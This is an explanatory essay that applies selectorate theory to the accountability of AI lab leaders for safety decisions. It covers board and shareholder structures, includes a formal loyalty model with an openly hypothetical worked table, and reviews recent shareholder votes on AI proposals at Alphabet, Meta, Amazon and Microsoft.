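# Selectorate size and the accountability of AI lab leaders for safety decisions

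## Who chooses, keeps and removes the head of a company

Selectorate theory, from political science, explains how leaders keep their posts. It relies mainly on two numbers, how many people could support a leader and how many of those the leader needs to stay in power. Political scientists developed the theory for governments, but they also apply it to any other organization with a leader, including companies. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have boards and investors like other companies. The theory gives reasons to doubt that a larger board or a wider circle of shareholders would make a lab's leaders answer for their safety decisions, even though more people would have a say.

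The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set the theory out at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They wanted to explain why leaders who bring peace and prosperity lose office while others stay in power despite corruption, war and misery they caused. They assume that a leader wants above all to stay in power and that nobody can do so alone. Every leader must therefore keep some set of supporters better off than a rival would.

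### Three groups around a leader

In *Holding On To Power*, an extract from their popular book on selectorate theory, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2024) sort the people around a leader into three nested groups. The largest is the nominal selectorate, which includes everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. In the Soviet Union, this was every adult citizen, although the ballot usually offered only a yes or a no to the Communist Party's candidate. In a publicly traded company, it is every holder of voting shares, often millions of people.

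The real selectorate is the people within the nominal selectorate whose choices in practice decide who leads. In the Soviet Union, it was the voting members of the Communist Party. In a company, it is the directors and the largest shareholders, who may be rich individuals or institutions such as pension funds.

The winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader must keep to stay in post, and its members are the leader's essential supporters. In the Soviet Union, it was a small circle inside the Communist Party that picked the candidates, controlled policy and could bring down the general secretary. In most listed companies, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith count a few senior managers and the board as the winning coalition, often no more than 10 to 15 people in all.

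*The Dictator's Handbook* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2011) uses Wall Street to show why the smallest group matters most. After American taxpayers rescued the big banks in the 2008 financial crisis, the banks went on paying large bonuses despite public fury. The book argues that they did so because only senior management and the board could depose a bank's chief executive, and those were the people receiving the bonuses. The public had no vote, so its anger put nobody's job at risk. This is a simpler explanation than the one commentators gave, which was that the bankers were tone-deaf.

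The formal versions of the theory compare the size of a single selectorate, S, with the size of the winning coalition, W. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) defines it as everyone with a chance of joining the winning coalition. The definitions differ slightly, but in politics they often cover much the same people. When Richard I of England died in 1199, 197 barons and the pope chose among three candidates, and the new king would have looked for his main supporters in much the same group.

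In a business, the two definitions give different selectorates. Someone with twenty shares has a vote but next to no chance of a seat on the board. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2004), who apply the theory to companies in *The Political Economy of Corporate Fraud*, accept this and conclude that a firm's effective selectorate is much smaller than its list of shareholders suggests. It shrinks further as ownership becomes more concentrated. A leader's security depends on the number of people from whom he or she could actually draw supporters, and this is the relevant sense of selectorate size for the argument about AI labs.

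### From shareholders to directors to chief executive

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts a company's business and affairs under the direction of its board, unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the directors, who hire the chief executive, oversee the work, and dismiss the chief executive if they lose confidence. A shareholder who wants a new chief executive therefore has to persuade the directors or replace them.

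Delaware's courts enforce this arrangement quite strictly. In 2015 a company's majority stockholder, John Gorman, relied on a bylaw that let stockholders remove officers directly, and the Court of Chancery struck the bylaw down. According to Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone*, the court reasoned that such a rule would keep directors from one of their most important functions. Stockholders can remove officers if the charter expressly grants them that power, but few outsiders will ever have the chance to write a charter.

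Shareholders' power over directors depends on how the company arranges its elections. If the whole board stands for election every year, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director, with or without cause, as *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017) explains. Many companies instead stagger the terms so that only some seats come up each year, and their shareholders generally need cause to remove a director. Directors cannot remove one another, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*, and in 2010 the Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that would have reduced the size of a board, because it conflicted with the rules on removal.

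Several AI labs do not follow this ordinary chain. A nonprofit has no owners. Some nonprofits have members who elect the board, but in one without members the sitting directors choose their successors, so the nominal selectorate, the real selectorate and the board are the same few people. A state attorney general can sue if the directors misuse charitable assets, but has no vote on who they are. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is headed by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of the for-profit company.

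A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one, and it says its directors may consider the effects on outsiders when deciding, for example, whether to release a particular AI system. The form changes what directors consider but not who picks them. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors of an ordinary corporation, and Anthropic acknowledges that public-benefit status does not by itself make directors answerable to anyone else. For that reason, it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board and may not directly hold company stock.

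Companies with multi-class shares give some shares more votes than others. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and a founder owns ten that carry ten votes each while the other 90 carry one each. The founder then casts 100 of the 190 votes and controls every election with a tenth of the stock, whether the other 90 shares belong to one fund or to ninety strangers. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith point out that voting shares sell for more than non-voting shares in the same company, by a small margin in the United States and by 82 percent in one estimate for Italy. They interpret the premium as the price of a chance to join the winning coalition. It could also reflect what a bidder would pay for the votes in a takeover, so it is good evidence that control is worth money but weak evidence for their theory in particular.

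### Two meanings of "replaceable"

The word "replaceable" is ambiguous here because it can describe either the leader or the essential supporters. Supporters are replaceable when the leader can easily find others to fill their places. That makes it harder for them to replace the leader, which they must be able to do easily for the leader to be accountable.

For example, a director who helps vote the chief executive out may lose a seat that brings pay, standing and some influence, and that is fairly secure under the present chief executive. A rival may promise to keep everyone who helps, but can break that promise after taking over. If hundreds of qualified people would like the seat, the director has a good chance of being replaced, so it is safer to stay loyal, even to a leader who is doing badly. If only a few people could fill it, the successor will probably need the same director again,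 so rebelling carries little risk. In the theory's formal model, the strength of this loyalty depends on the ratio of W to S.

When Louis XIV took control of the French government in 1661, the old military nobility had already rebelled once, during his childhood. He opened the officer corps and the royal administration to a new class of aristocrats and to some commoners, which left the old families with many competitors for their places at court. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith see this as an example of a general method, in which a leader keeps current supporters loyal by enlarging the pool of people who could replace them. The Soviet Union did something similar on a much larger scale. Almost any citizen had a small chance of rising to prominence, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues observe, so the leadership never ran short of substitutes for a disloyal official.

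This picture fits companies less well than royal courts. A king could dismiss a courtier, but a chief executive has no legal power to dismiss a director and has to rely on nominations, retirements and persuasion. These can still change a board considerably. When Carly Fiorina became chief executive of the computer maker Hewlett-Packard in 1999, its board had 14 members, including three relatives of the founders and three current or retired employees. The board had 11 members a year later and ten by 2001. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith read the shrinkage as an effort to build a smaller and more loyal coalition. If so, it failed, because the board forced Fiorina out in February 2005. They explain the difficulty by arguing that the founding families owned so much stock that they cared more about the company's performance than about the perks of a directorship. Such directors have less to fear from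 a new chief executive, so the loyalty argument is strongest for directors who mainly value the seat itself.

### What it means to answer for a safety decision

A safety decision is a choice to train, release, delay, restrict or halt an AI system in view of the harm it could do. A lab's leaders make one when they delay a model to test it further for catastrophic risk, and also when they skip those tests to beat a competitor to market.

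A leader is accountable for safety if a bad safety decision is likely to get the leader dismissed, or if fear of dismissal makes the leader change course. Hewlett-Packard's shares fell from about $53 just before Fiorina's appointment to about $20 when Fiorina left. A board that dismisses a chief executive over such a fall holds that person accountable for the share price, not for safety. The same board might tolerate repeated reckless product launches if the share price rose. It might even dismiss a chief executive for a good safety decision, such as an expensive delay, and a leader who is easy to remove is also more vulnerable to this.

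Counting dismissals is a poor way to measure accountability, because a sensible leader who fears dismissal adjusts to avoid it. *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) even treats a threat that reaches a crisis as a sign that the leader miscalculated. A lab that has never fired anyone over safety may therefore have a leader who constantly worries about being dismissed for it, or one who has no reason to worry.

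### Three things that "broader" can mean

Broadening control of a company can mean adding directors, adding shareholders, or requiring more votes to remove its head. These changes do not all affect the head's accountability in the same direction.

If a board of nine can dismiss the chief executive by simple majority, the chief executive must keep the support of five directors, not counting the chief executive's own vote. On a board of fifteen, the number rises to eight. A larger board therefore formally requires a larger winning coalition, but if twelve of the fifteen directors follow the other three, the coalition the chief executive actually needs is hardly larger.

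If the number of shareholders rises from a thousand to a million while the board stays at nine, the leader still needs the support of five directors. The selectorate may grow, but only if the new shareholders have votes and some of them could plausibly supply a director. Adding holders of non-voting shares does not enlarge it.

Requiring a supermajority to remove a chief executive shrinks the group that the executive has to please, although the rule sounds more inclusive. On a board of nine directors, a chief executive needs five supporters to survive a simple majority vote, but only four if removal takes a two-thirds majority. The same holds when shareholders vote to remove directors. Nutrisystem, a weight-loss company, had a bylaw that required a supermajority for this, and a shareholder challenged it in court. In *Frechter v. Zier*, the Court of Chancery found the bylaw unlawful because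 the Delaware statute gives the power to a simple majority of the voting shares (National Law Review, 2017).

### Four answers

There are four main answers to whether a broader base would make the head of an AI lab more accountable for safety, and they imply quite different company structures.

- Selectorate theory implies that a wider pool of possible supporters protects the leader, so that spreading the shares more widely will weaken accountability unless the number of supporters the leader must keep rises with it.
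- The case for shareholder power is that directors will restrain or dismiss a reckless leader only if shareholders have enough votes to throw the directors themselves out.
- Those who favor a small independent body want people with no financial stake in the company to choose its directors, because investors stand to profit from haste and the public bears much of the risk.
- Defenders of founder control reply that only a leader whom investors cannot remove is free to turn down a profitable but dangerous release.

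## Selectorate theory's answer: a wide pool of possible supporters protects the leader

According to selectorate theory, a wide pool of possible supporters protects the leader because supporters who are easy to replace stay loyal. In their 2004 paper on companies, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith model this argument mathematically, with a chief executive as the leader.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that managers want money but care most about keeping their jobs, because they value years of income over a quick gain and like being in control. Economists who study companies often worry instead that managers will enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense if nothing stops them.

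### How a rival can take over

In each period the company has a fixed amount of resources, R, which the chief executive can hand out as private or public goods. Private goods, such as pay, perks and board seats, go only to the chief executive's essential supporters. Public goods go to everyone in the group. In the corporate model these are dividends and a higher share price, since every share gains equally from them. Whatever the chief executive can avoid handing out is slack, which he or she can keep or spend on other things.

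The contest has three steps, which repeat indefinitely:

1. The chief executive and a rival each name a coalition of W people and announce what they will provide in private and public goods.
2. The members of the selectorate choose between the two. The rival wins only if fewer than W members of the chief executive's coalition stay loyal and all W members of the rival's own coalition back the rival.
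3. Everyone learns which people the winner likes best, and the next period begins with a new rival.

The chief executive's coalition has exactly W members, so losing even one endangers the job. The rival can easily find the other W − 1 backers outside the coalition, among people who currently receive no private goods and have nothing to lose. The contest therefore depends only on whether one current supporter will defect.

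Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call a leader's personal likes and dislikes "affinities." In the corporate model, affinities only break ties, but it matters a great deal when people learn about them. The chief executive has already chosen the W people he or she likes best, so they can expect to keep their places. Nobody knows a rival's affinities until the rival has taken over and picks a permanent coalition. The rival then fills W places from S people, each equally likely to be a favorite, so the person whose defection made the takeover possible has only a W/S chance of a lasting place.

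The rival may have promised more, but nobody can enforce that promise. The paper also quotes the economist Michael Weisbach's observation that directors who work for the company have careers tied to the chief executive's, so they are generally unable or unwilling to remove that person. The argument applies less well to outside directors with careers of their own.

### The condition for loyalty

A rival's best possible offer is to hand out everything the company has in the first period. After that, the rival is simply the new leader and spends no more than the old one did. A defector therefore gets one windfall, followed by an uncertain future. A supporter stays loyal if

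v(m) / (1 − d) ≥ v(R) + d / (1 − d) × [(W/S) × v(m) + (1 − W/S) × u(m)]

The terms have these meanings:

- m is the amount the leader spends on private and public goods in each period, and R is everything available.
- v(m) is what one period is worth to someone inside the coalition, who enjoys both kinds of goods.
- u(m) is what the same period is worth to someone outside it, who gets only the public goods.
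- d is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much people care about the next period compared with this one.

The left side is the value of staying with the present leader forever. On the right, v(R) is the windfall, and the part in square brackets is the average value of a later period under the rival, with a W/S chance of being inside the coalition and a 1 − W/S chance of being outside. The same condition is easier to interpret after some rearranging:

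(1 − d) × [v(R) − v(m)] ≤ d × (1 − W/S) × [v(m) − u(m)]

The left side is now the immediate gain from defecting. The right side is the expected loss afterwards, which is the chance of exclusion multiplied by the value of the private goods, where d sets how much the future counts. A leader who wants to keep as much as possible will cut spending until the two sides are equal.

Both of the model's main results follow from this. If S grows while W stays the same, a defector is more likely to lose the private goods permanently. This raises the expected loss from defecting, so the leader can spend less and still keep everyone loyal, and slack rises. If W grows while S stays the same, a defector has a better chance of a place under the rival, and the private goods are worth less to each person because the leader has to divide them among more people. This reduces the expected loss from defecting,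 so the leader has to spend more, and slack falls.

A larger coalition also gives the leader more reason to provide public goods instead of private rewards. In their 2002 paper on governments, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues imagine a leader with $1,000 who could either divide the money among the essential supporters or buy a public good worth $20 to each person. Ten supporters would prefer the money, at $100 each, but a hundred would get only $10 each and so would prefer the public good, which also benefits everyone outside the coalition.

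No leader is ever dismissed in the model, because everyone knows what everyone else can offer and the leader always spends exactly enough to survive. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue less formally that slack makes a leader's job more secure, since a chief executive with plenty in reserve can make up for a bad year by paying supporters more. The argument is plausible, and it applies to accountability for safety decisions. A leader with a lot of slack can make a bad safety decision without coming close to dismissal, so fear of losing the job gives little reason to avoid one.

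### A worked illustration

An example with invented numbers gives a sense of how strong these effects can be. It is only an illustration, and the percentages describe no real company. Suppose a supporter's satisfaction is √x + √g, where x is the amount of public goods and g is the amount of private goods for each supporter. The square roots mean that each extra unit adds less than the one before. A unit of public goods costs p. Giving every supporter a unit of private goods costs W, since there are W of them. The leader then has to spend a share k² of all resources, where

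k = (1 − d) / (1 − d + d × a)

a = (1 − W/S) × p / (W + p)

The fraction p/(W + p) is the share of a supporter's satisfaction that comes from private goods. Multiplying it by the chance of exclusion gives a, the proportion of satisfaction that a defector can expect to lose in each later period. If a is zero, k equals 1 and the leader has to spend everything. With d = 0.5 and p = 10, the results are as follows.

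| Essential supporters (W) | Pool (S) | Defector's chance of a place | Share the leader must spend | Slack | Share of all resources spent on public goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 50% | 54% | 46% | 16% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.4% | 34% | 66% | 10% |
| 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 42% | 58% | 18% |
| 8 | 16 | 50% | 61% | 39% | 27% |

Widening the pool from eight people to 1,000 cuts the share of resources the leader must spend from 54 percent to 34 percent. The leader still depends on the same four people, but each of them is now almost certain to lose out after a change of leader.

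Doubling the coalition to eight then raises the figure to 42 percent, still well below the original 54. With a pool of 1,000, the leader would need about 18 essential supporters to face as much pressure as with four supporters from a pool of eight. A reform that adds a few directors and many possible replacements could therefore leave the chief executive safer.

If the coalition doubles from four to eight and the pool from eight to 16, a defector's chance of a place stays at one in two. But the leader has to spend more, 61 percent instead of 54, because the private goods are worth less to each supporter. The size of the coalition therefore matters in itself, as well as through the ratio W/S.

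The exact percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. With d at 0.9 instead of 0.5, a leader with four supporters from a pool of eight would have to spend only about 6 percent of resources, because patient supporters care more about keeping their places. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues prove the general result that, in their theory, more patient supporters receive less. Only the direction of the changes in the table carries over to real organizations.

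### Twelve insiders and a million shareholders

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith illustrate this with share ownership. The typical company in their data has about 12 officers and directors. If a company issued only 100 shares, very few people or institutions could afford one, and anyone who wanted to become chief executive would have to find support among the 100 owners. Each owner would have about a 12 percent chance of a place in a future coalition. If a million people owned one share each, an insider's chance of a place under a new chief executive would be negligible, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that the current one would have little to fear even after appalling results.

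Their conclusion is stronger than their model supports, because almost all of the leader's protection comes from the first hundred or so possible replacements. With 12 insiders and a pool of 100, a defector already has an 88 percent chance of exclusion. Raising the pool to a million makes exclusion almost certain, but it increases the expected loss from defecting by no more than about 14 percent for any given level of private goods. In the illustration above, the share the leader must spend would fall only from 51 percent to 47 percent.

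The warning about wide pools therefore matters most for organizations whose pool is still small. A lab whose directors come from a close circle of founders and early investors could change a great deal by opening its board to hundreds of qualified outsiders, but a listed company with thousands of shareholders would hardly change if it added a million more, especially since few of them could ever become directors.

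In most companies large owners hold much of the stock, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect moderate concentration to make chief executives less secure, since it shrinks the pool of possible supporters. If the chief executive owns the large block, the effect eventually reverses as the block grows, because chief executives won't vote to dismiss themselves. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add that a controlling block can be much smaller than half of the shares if the rest are widely scattered. Spreading the other shares among more people can therefore help a founder even if it doesn't make supporters more loyal, because no other shareholder is big enough to mount a challenge.

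In *Why Big Corporations are Like Rigged Election Autocracies*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2011) compare large public companies to autocracies where millions of people can vote but a small group decides who rules. They expect insiders to keep prospering at everyone else's expense until these companies change how they are governed.

Small shareholders, like voters in a rigged election, can have a vote without having influence. But a dictator's officials can invent the result, while a company has to count the votes its shareholders cast, and a court can overturn the result if it does not. Small shareholders in an ordinary company lack influence mainly because it is hard for so many people to act together and because they often have no rival candidates to vote for, problems that may be easier to fix than fraud.

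### Enlarging the group the leader needs

Under the model, the remedy is to increase the number of people the leader must keep satisfied. Increasing only the number who could replace those supporters makes the problem worse. In a democracy the two numbers tend to rise together, because a majority requires more votes when there are more voters. In a 2011 talk, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used this to argue that letting immigrants become citizens improves policy, although policy would suffer if the pool of possible supporters grew faster than the coalition the leader needs. A company has no such automatic link, because adding shareholders does not add directors.

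In the same talk, the speakers said that a country needed 12 votes on the executive committee of FIFA, football's world governing body, to host the World Cup, and that the going bribe was about $800,000 a vote. They said a city bidding for the Olympic Games needed about 55 votes, with bribes of about $200,000 each. They suggested giving the World Cup decision to around 600 people, three or four from each country, to make bribery much harder.

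These figures are rough and cover only two organizations. Buying the whole decision cost a bidder nearly the same in both cases, about $10 million for the World Cup and $11 million for the Olympics, but the amount each voter stood to gain differed. That difference still matters because a voter with less to gain from a bribe has less reason to ignore the quality of the bid. With several thousand voters, a bidder would do better to offer good stadiums.

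Bueno de Mesquita and Smith were skeptical of stricter rules of conduct as an alternative. They said Sepp Blatter, then FIFA's president, had used corruption allegations to get rid of rivals for his job. A lab could have a similar problem if it adopted a strict safety code but let the chief executive decide when to enforce it and against whom.

The model also implies a less obvious reform, making the essential supporters harder to replace. The speakers noted that a theocracy has few possible replacements for its senior figures, because they need religious training, and that leaders in such systems have more trouble keeping supporters in line. By the same logic, a lab that required some of its directors to have rare technical expertise in AI safety would shrink the pool of candidates for those seats. Those directors could oppose the chief executive with less fear, since any new chief executive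 would probably need them too.

Leaders have good reason to resist such changes. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that a leader does best with a small coalition and a large pool, while people outside the coalition do best with the opposite. Coalition members always lose when the pool grows. When the coalition grows, each member at first gets less, because more people share the private goods, but beyond a certain size each gets more, because the leader must spend much more in total. In the worked illustration with a pool of 1,000, the turning point comes at about 20 members. A board of five or ten might therefore side with the chief executive against adding members, even though the company's other shareholders would benefit.

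The two results hold only while the coalition is no larger than about half of the pool. Beyond that point, the leader can survive by keeping just enough people from joining the rival, and raising W further makes this easier. Requiring a board supermajority to remove a chief executive has the same effect.

Some political scientists doubt that larger coalitions lead to public goods. Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, show that this result depends on modeling choices that the theory's core assumptions do not justify. In their simpler models, a leader with a large coalition may instead provide club goods, which benefit everyone in a group but no one outside it. Similarly, an AI lab's chief executive who had to satisfy a much larger group of investors might work hard for all of them and still do nothing for the public, which would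 bear much of the harm from a dangerous AI system.

### Assumptions that an AI lab may break

*Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, an article on applying the theory to autocracies, also questions whether S and W are meaningful where formal rules for replacing a leader are missing or make no difference. Most companies should be easier to analyze in this respect, because law and charter specify who may dismiss the chief executive. But AI labs may violate several of the theory's more specific assumptions.

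One of these is an endless supply of challengers. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give the chief executive a new rival in every period, which they describe as a technical convenience. Few people have the experience to run a leading AI lab, and fewer still would have the confidence of its researchers and investors. If directors see no credible replacement, the chief executive's job is safe whatever the values of S and W.

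The model also assumes that supporters can remove the leader only by installing a rival who already has a full coalition. A real board can dismiss a chief executive first and look for a successor afterwards. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have considered a similar rule for governments, and they conjecture that the leader would keep more supporters than necessary in order to survive a few defections. If they are right, a board willing to act without a successor has more power than the basic model implies.

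The model also assumes that supporters trust the leader to keep them. In *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, Zeilberger (2024) finds that if they are just as unsure about the leader as about the rival, the incumbent's advantage disappears and the leader must match the rival's best offer. Zeilberger regards complete trust and complete uncertainty as extremes, with most real cases in between. A chief executive who keeps replacing directors and senior managers makes supporters less sure of being kept, and may lose more loyalty than the new appointments bring in. Carly Fiorina's changes to the Hewlett-Packard board could have backfired in this way, although there is no direct evidence that they did.

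In a 2022 lecture, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith described newer results in which supporters who survive several reshuffles become more confident of their places, so a long-serving leader can keep them loyal with smaller rewards. By that reasoning, the pool of possible replacements protects an established founder more than it protects a recently appointed chief executive.

The loyalty argument also requires supporters to fear losing their private goods. If they have none to lose, v(m) and u(m) are equal, and the expected loss from defecting is zero. The size of the pool then has no effect on their loyalty. Some people who oversee AI labs may be close to this position. The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board may not directly hold company stock, although they may still value the standing and influence that come with the role. Wealthy directors with secure reputations elsewhere would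 also have little to fear.

The model also assumes that whoever wins the contest takes over the company's resources, R, and that a defeated supporter cannot take any of them away. This is reasonable for a mine or an oil field, but much less so for a lab whose value lies largely in its researchers and its access to computing power. Employees can resign, and investors can withhold money or computers. In November 2023, pressure from OpenAI's staff and its main investor helped bring back a chief executive whom the board had dismissed. People with that kind of leverage may be essential supporters even if they have no vote.

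Finally, everyone in the model can see how the leader is performing and what a rival could offer. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith wrote their paper about companies where this is not true, because managers had falsified their accounts. They argue that chief executives who depend on a large coalition have the strongest motive to misreport, since they are the most likely to lose their jobs over poor results, and their tests on American companies support this. This complicates the theory's own advice, because giving more directors real power over a lab's chief executive would make a bad safety record riskier for the chief executive, but also create a stronger reason to hide it.

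## The case for giving shareholders more votes

Selectorate theory implies that a leader should depend on more people, and advocates of shareholder power would achieve this by making directors easier to vote out. The best-known advocate, Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk, wants to make existing shareholders' votes count, not to increase the number of shareholders.

### Elections that directors can lose

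American judges rarely second-guess directors' business decisions, partly because they assume that shareholders can replace bad directors. *The Myth of the Shareholder Franchise* (Bebchuk, 2007) checks this assumption against the 303 contested shareholder votes that a specialist firm recorded from 1996 to 2005. Most concerned mergers, sales and other matters. Only 118 involved rival candidates trying to take over a company to run it better. Only 24 of those companies were worth more than $200 million, and the rivals won at eight of them.

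Bebchuk doubts that contests are rare because fear of them makes directors behave well. He cites the hundreds of companies that had to correct their published earnings in those years and the many boards that ignored resolutions passed by a majority of shareholders. Even an opponent writing for the Cato Institute accepts that removing a board is difficult and expensive for shareholders, and disputes only whether making it easier would help.

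Four rule changes would make directors' seats less safe, but they differ in how they affect the number of votes directors need. Suppose a company has 1,000 voting shares and the holders of 800 of them vote.

Under plurality voting, which was the default when Bebchuk wrote, the candidate with the most votes wins. A director with no opponent therefore needs only one vote, even if the holders of the other 799 shares withhold theirs. Majority voting raises the number to about 400. The rule is weaker if the board can ignore the result. At Alphabet, which owns Google, a director who doesn't win a majority must offer to resign, but a committee of the board reviews the offer.

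Shareholders with access to the company's ballot can nominate opponents to the board's candidates. Companies send shareholders a form that looks like a ballot, but as *The Bizarre Law and Economics of Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2012) explains, it instructs the board how to vote their shares. The board chooses the names on it. Bebchuk would let shareholders with a large enough stake add candidates, and would have the company repay challengers who win, say, a third of the vote. A director who faces one opponent needs 401 of the 800 votes, even under plurality voting. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted an access rule in 2010, but a federal appeals court struck it down a year later.

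If all directors stand for election together, they must win every election to keep control. On a staggered board of nine with three seats open each year, a rival group must win two elections at least a year apart to gain a majority, so the sitting directors keep control if they win either one. Bebchuk cares more about having real contests than about having them annually. He would accept electing the whole board every two or three years, because directors who constantly face replacement might think only of the short term.

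Removal without cause lets shareholders act before the next election, but it is a weaker threat than an election because it takes a majority of all voting shares. In the example, opponents would need 501 of the 800 votes cast, so a director could survive with only 300 votes in support.

Bebchuk (2004), in *The Case for Increasing Shareholder Power*, proposes letting shareholders change a company's charter without waiting for the board to suggest it. They could then add to the charter a power to dismiss the chief executive directly. Shareholders of an AI lab could also delete a safety commitment from its charter.

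These reforms make loyalty to the chief executive riskier by increasing the support that directors need. They do not enlarge the selectorate. In the theory's basic model, a supporter who stays loyal keeps their place indefinitely, but a director who faces real elections can lose their seat by protecting an unpopular chief executive, however large the pool of replacements is.

Bebchuk, however, supports shareholder power only as a means of raising the value of shares, and says he would gladly do without it if companies performed better that way. His reforms would make lab leaders more accountable for safety decisions only where shareholders object to those decisions.

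### Who would use the votes

The standard objection is that most shareholders have no reason to study how to vote. Suppose someone owns $10,000 of a company's stock, and a better board would make it worth 5 percent more. That person would gain at most $500, and their votes will almost certainly not decide the election. Spending an evening comparing candidates would not be worth it for them, even though shareholders as a group would benefit if everyone did it.

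Running candidates has the same problem. In one of Bebchuk's examples, an investor owns 3 percent of a company worth $200 million. A campaign would cost the investor $500,000 and have an even chance of success. Victory would raise the company's value by 5 percent, and even defeat would raise it by 2 percent, because the challenge would frighten the directors. After the company spent $2 million defending its directors, shareholders would gain $5 million on average. The investor's share of that is $150,000, but the expected cost is $250,000, since the investor recovers the $500,000 only by winning. On these numbers, nobody with less than 5 percent of the stock would start a campaign.

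Cost matters much less at very large companies. If the same percentages held at a company worth $200 billion, the average gain would be $5 billion, and a campaign costing a hundred times as much would pay off for anyone with more than half a percent of the stock. Something else must discourage contests there. Bebchuk suggests that shareholders can't easily tell whether a rival would do better or just wants power, and that rivals often can't name their choice of chief executive in advance, because good candidates have jobs elsewhere.

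Defenders of shareholder power reply that small holders no longer matter much. A fund with $10 billion of the stock would gain $500 million from the better board, which justifies a lot of research. Proxy advisers, firms that research each ballot and recommend how to vote, spread the cost of that research over many clients. Activist funds, which buy a stake in a company to change how it is run, need to persuade only the largest holders.

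Some recent evidence supports this reply. Activists won every contested seat at two American companies, WEX and Ingles, in the first half of 2026, according to Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026). The law firm Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) reports that results differed sharply with the recommendations of ISS, a leading proxy adviser. That doesn't prove that ISS changes many votes, since it may recommend what investors already want.

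In selectorate theory, a company with a million small shareholders has a huge nominal selectorate that can hardly act. If a few dozen institutions hold most of the stock, they form a real selectorate small enough to coordinate, and the leader can't easily replace the votes of any one of them. This makes the objection that shareholders are apathetic much weaker.

But a small group is easier to win over with private goods. Bebchuk notes that money managers want business from the companies whose shares they hold, so they may hesitate to vote against the directors. Big mutual funds almost never run their own candidates for the board. The institutions with the most votes may therefore be unwilling to start a contest, and may depend on an activist fund that will start one only for a profit.

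### Investors' votes on AI

Shareholders can also vote on proposals from other shareholders, and some of these now concern AI. The most relevant results are from Alphabet, which owns the AI lab Google DeepMind; Meta, which builds its own models; and Microsoft and Amazon, which develop AI and have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic.

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The proposals differed each year, so the decline doesn't show that investors became less worried about AI. None of the proposals passed. Amazon investors rejected all 14 outside proposals on any subject in 2024 and all eight in 2025 (Bensinger, *Amazon investors again reject all shareholder proposals*, 2025).

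Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg hold shares with ten votes each, which give them more than half of the votes at their respective companies. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates how outside shareholders voted on shareholder proposals by assuming that all ten-vote shares were voted against the proposals and leaving those votes out. *Meta AGM Results*, by the blogger Mr. CorpGov, does the same with Zuckerberg's votes.

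The table combines these estimates with Amazon's own count (Amazon, 2025) and figures from Glass Lewis, PRI's *Human Rights Impact of AI Deployment at AMAZON.COM, INC*, TechGraph's *Alphabet shareholders reject all 13 proposals, re-elect entire board* and Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

| Company and year | What the proposal requested | Support | Estimated support without insiders |
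|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | Report on the data used in AI | 12.4% | – |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Action on AI-driven advertising and human rights | 14% | – |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on the data used in AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Formal oversight of AI by the board's audit committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Meta, 2025 | Report on the data used in AI | 9.9% | – |
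| Meta, 2026 | Report on the data used in AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta, 2026 | Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Amazon, 2025 | Report on the data used in AI | 10.7% | – |
| Amazon, 2025 | Outside review of how the board oversees AI's human rights risks | 10.3% | – |
| Amazon, 2025 | Report on climate goals and AI data centers | 20.1% | – |
| Amazon, 2026 | Report on climate goals and AI data centers | 18.4% | – |
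| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on whether customers misuse its AI and cloud services to violate human rights | over 26% | – |

The founders' votes guaranteed that the AI proposals in the table would fail at Alphabet and Meta, but the proposals would have failed without those votes too. Outside shareholders do oppose these boards on other matters. By the same method, about 96 percent of them at Alphabet and 85 percent at Meta supported giving every share one vote. Amazon and Microsoft are a simpler test because no founder controls the vote at either company, and their boards also defeated the AI proposals comfortably.

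Glass Lewis suggests that investors hesitate to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. But at Palantir, a software company that works for the military, 56 percent of non-insider investors voted for a review of the company's effects on human rights, according to a nun whose order filed the proposal.

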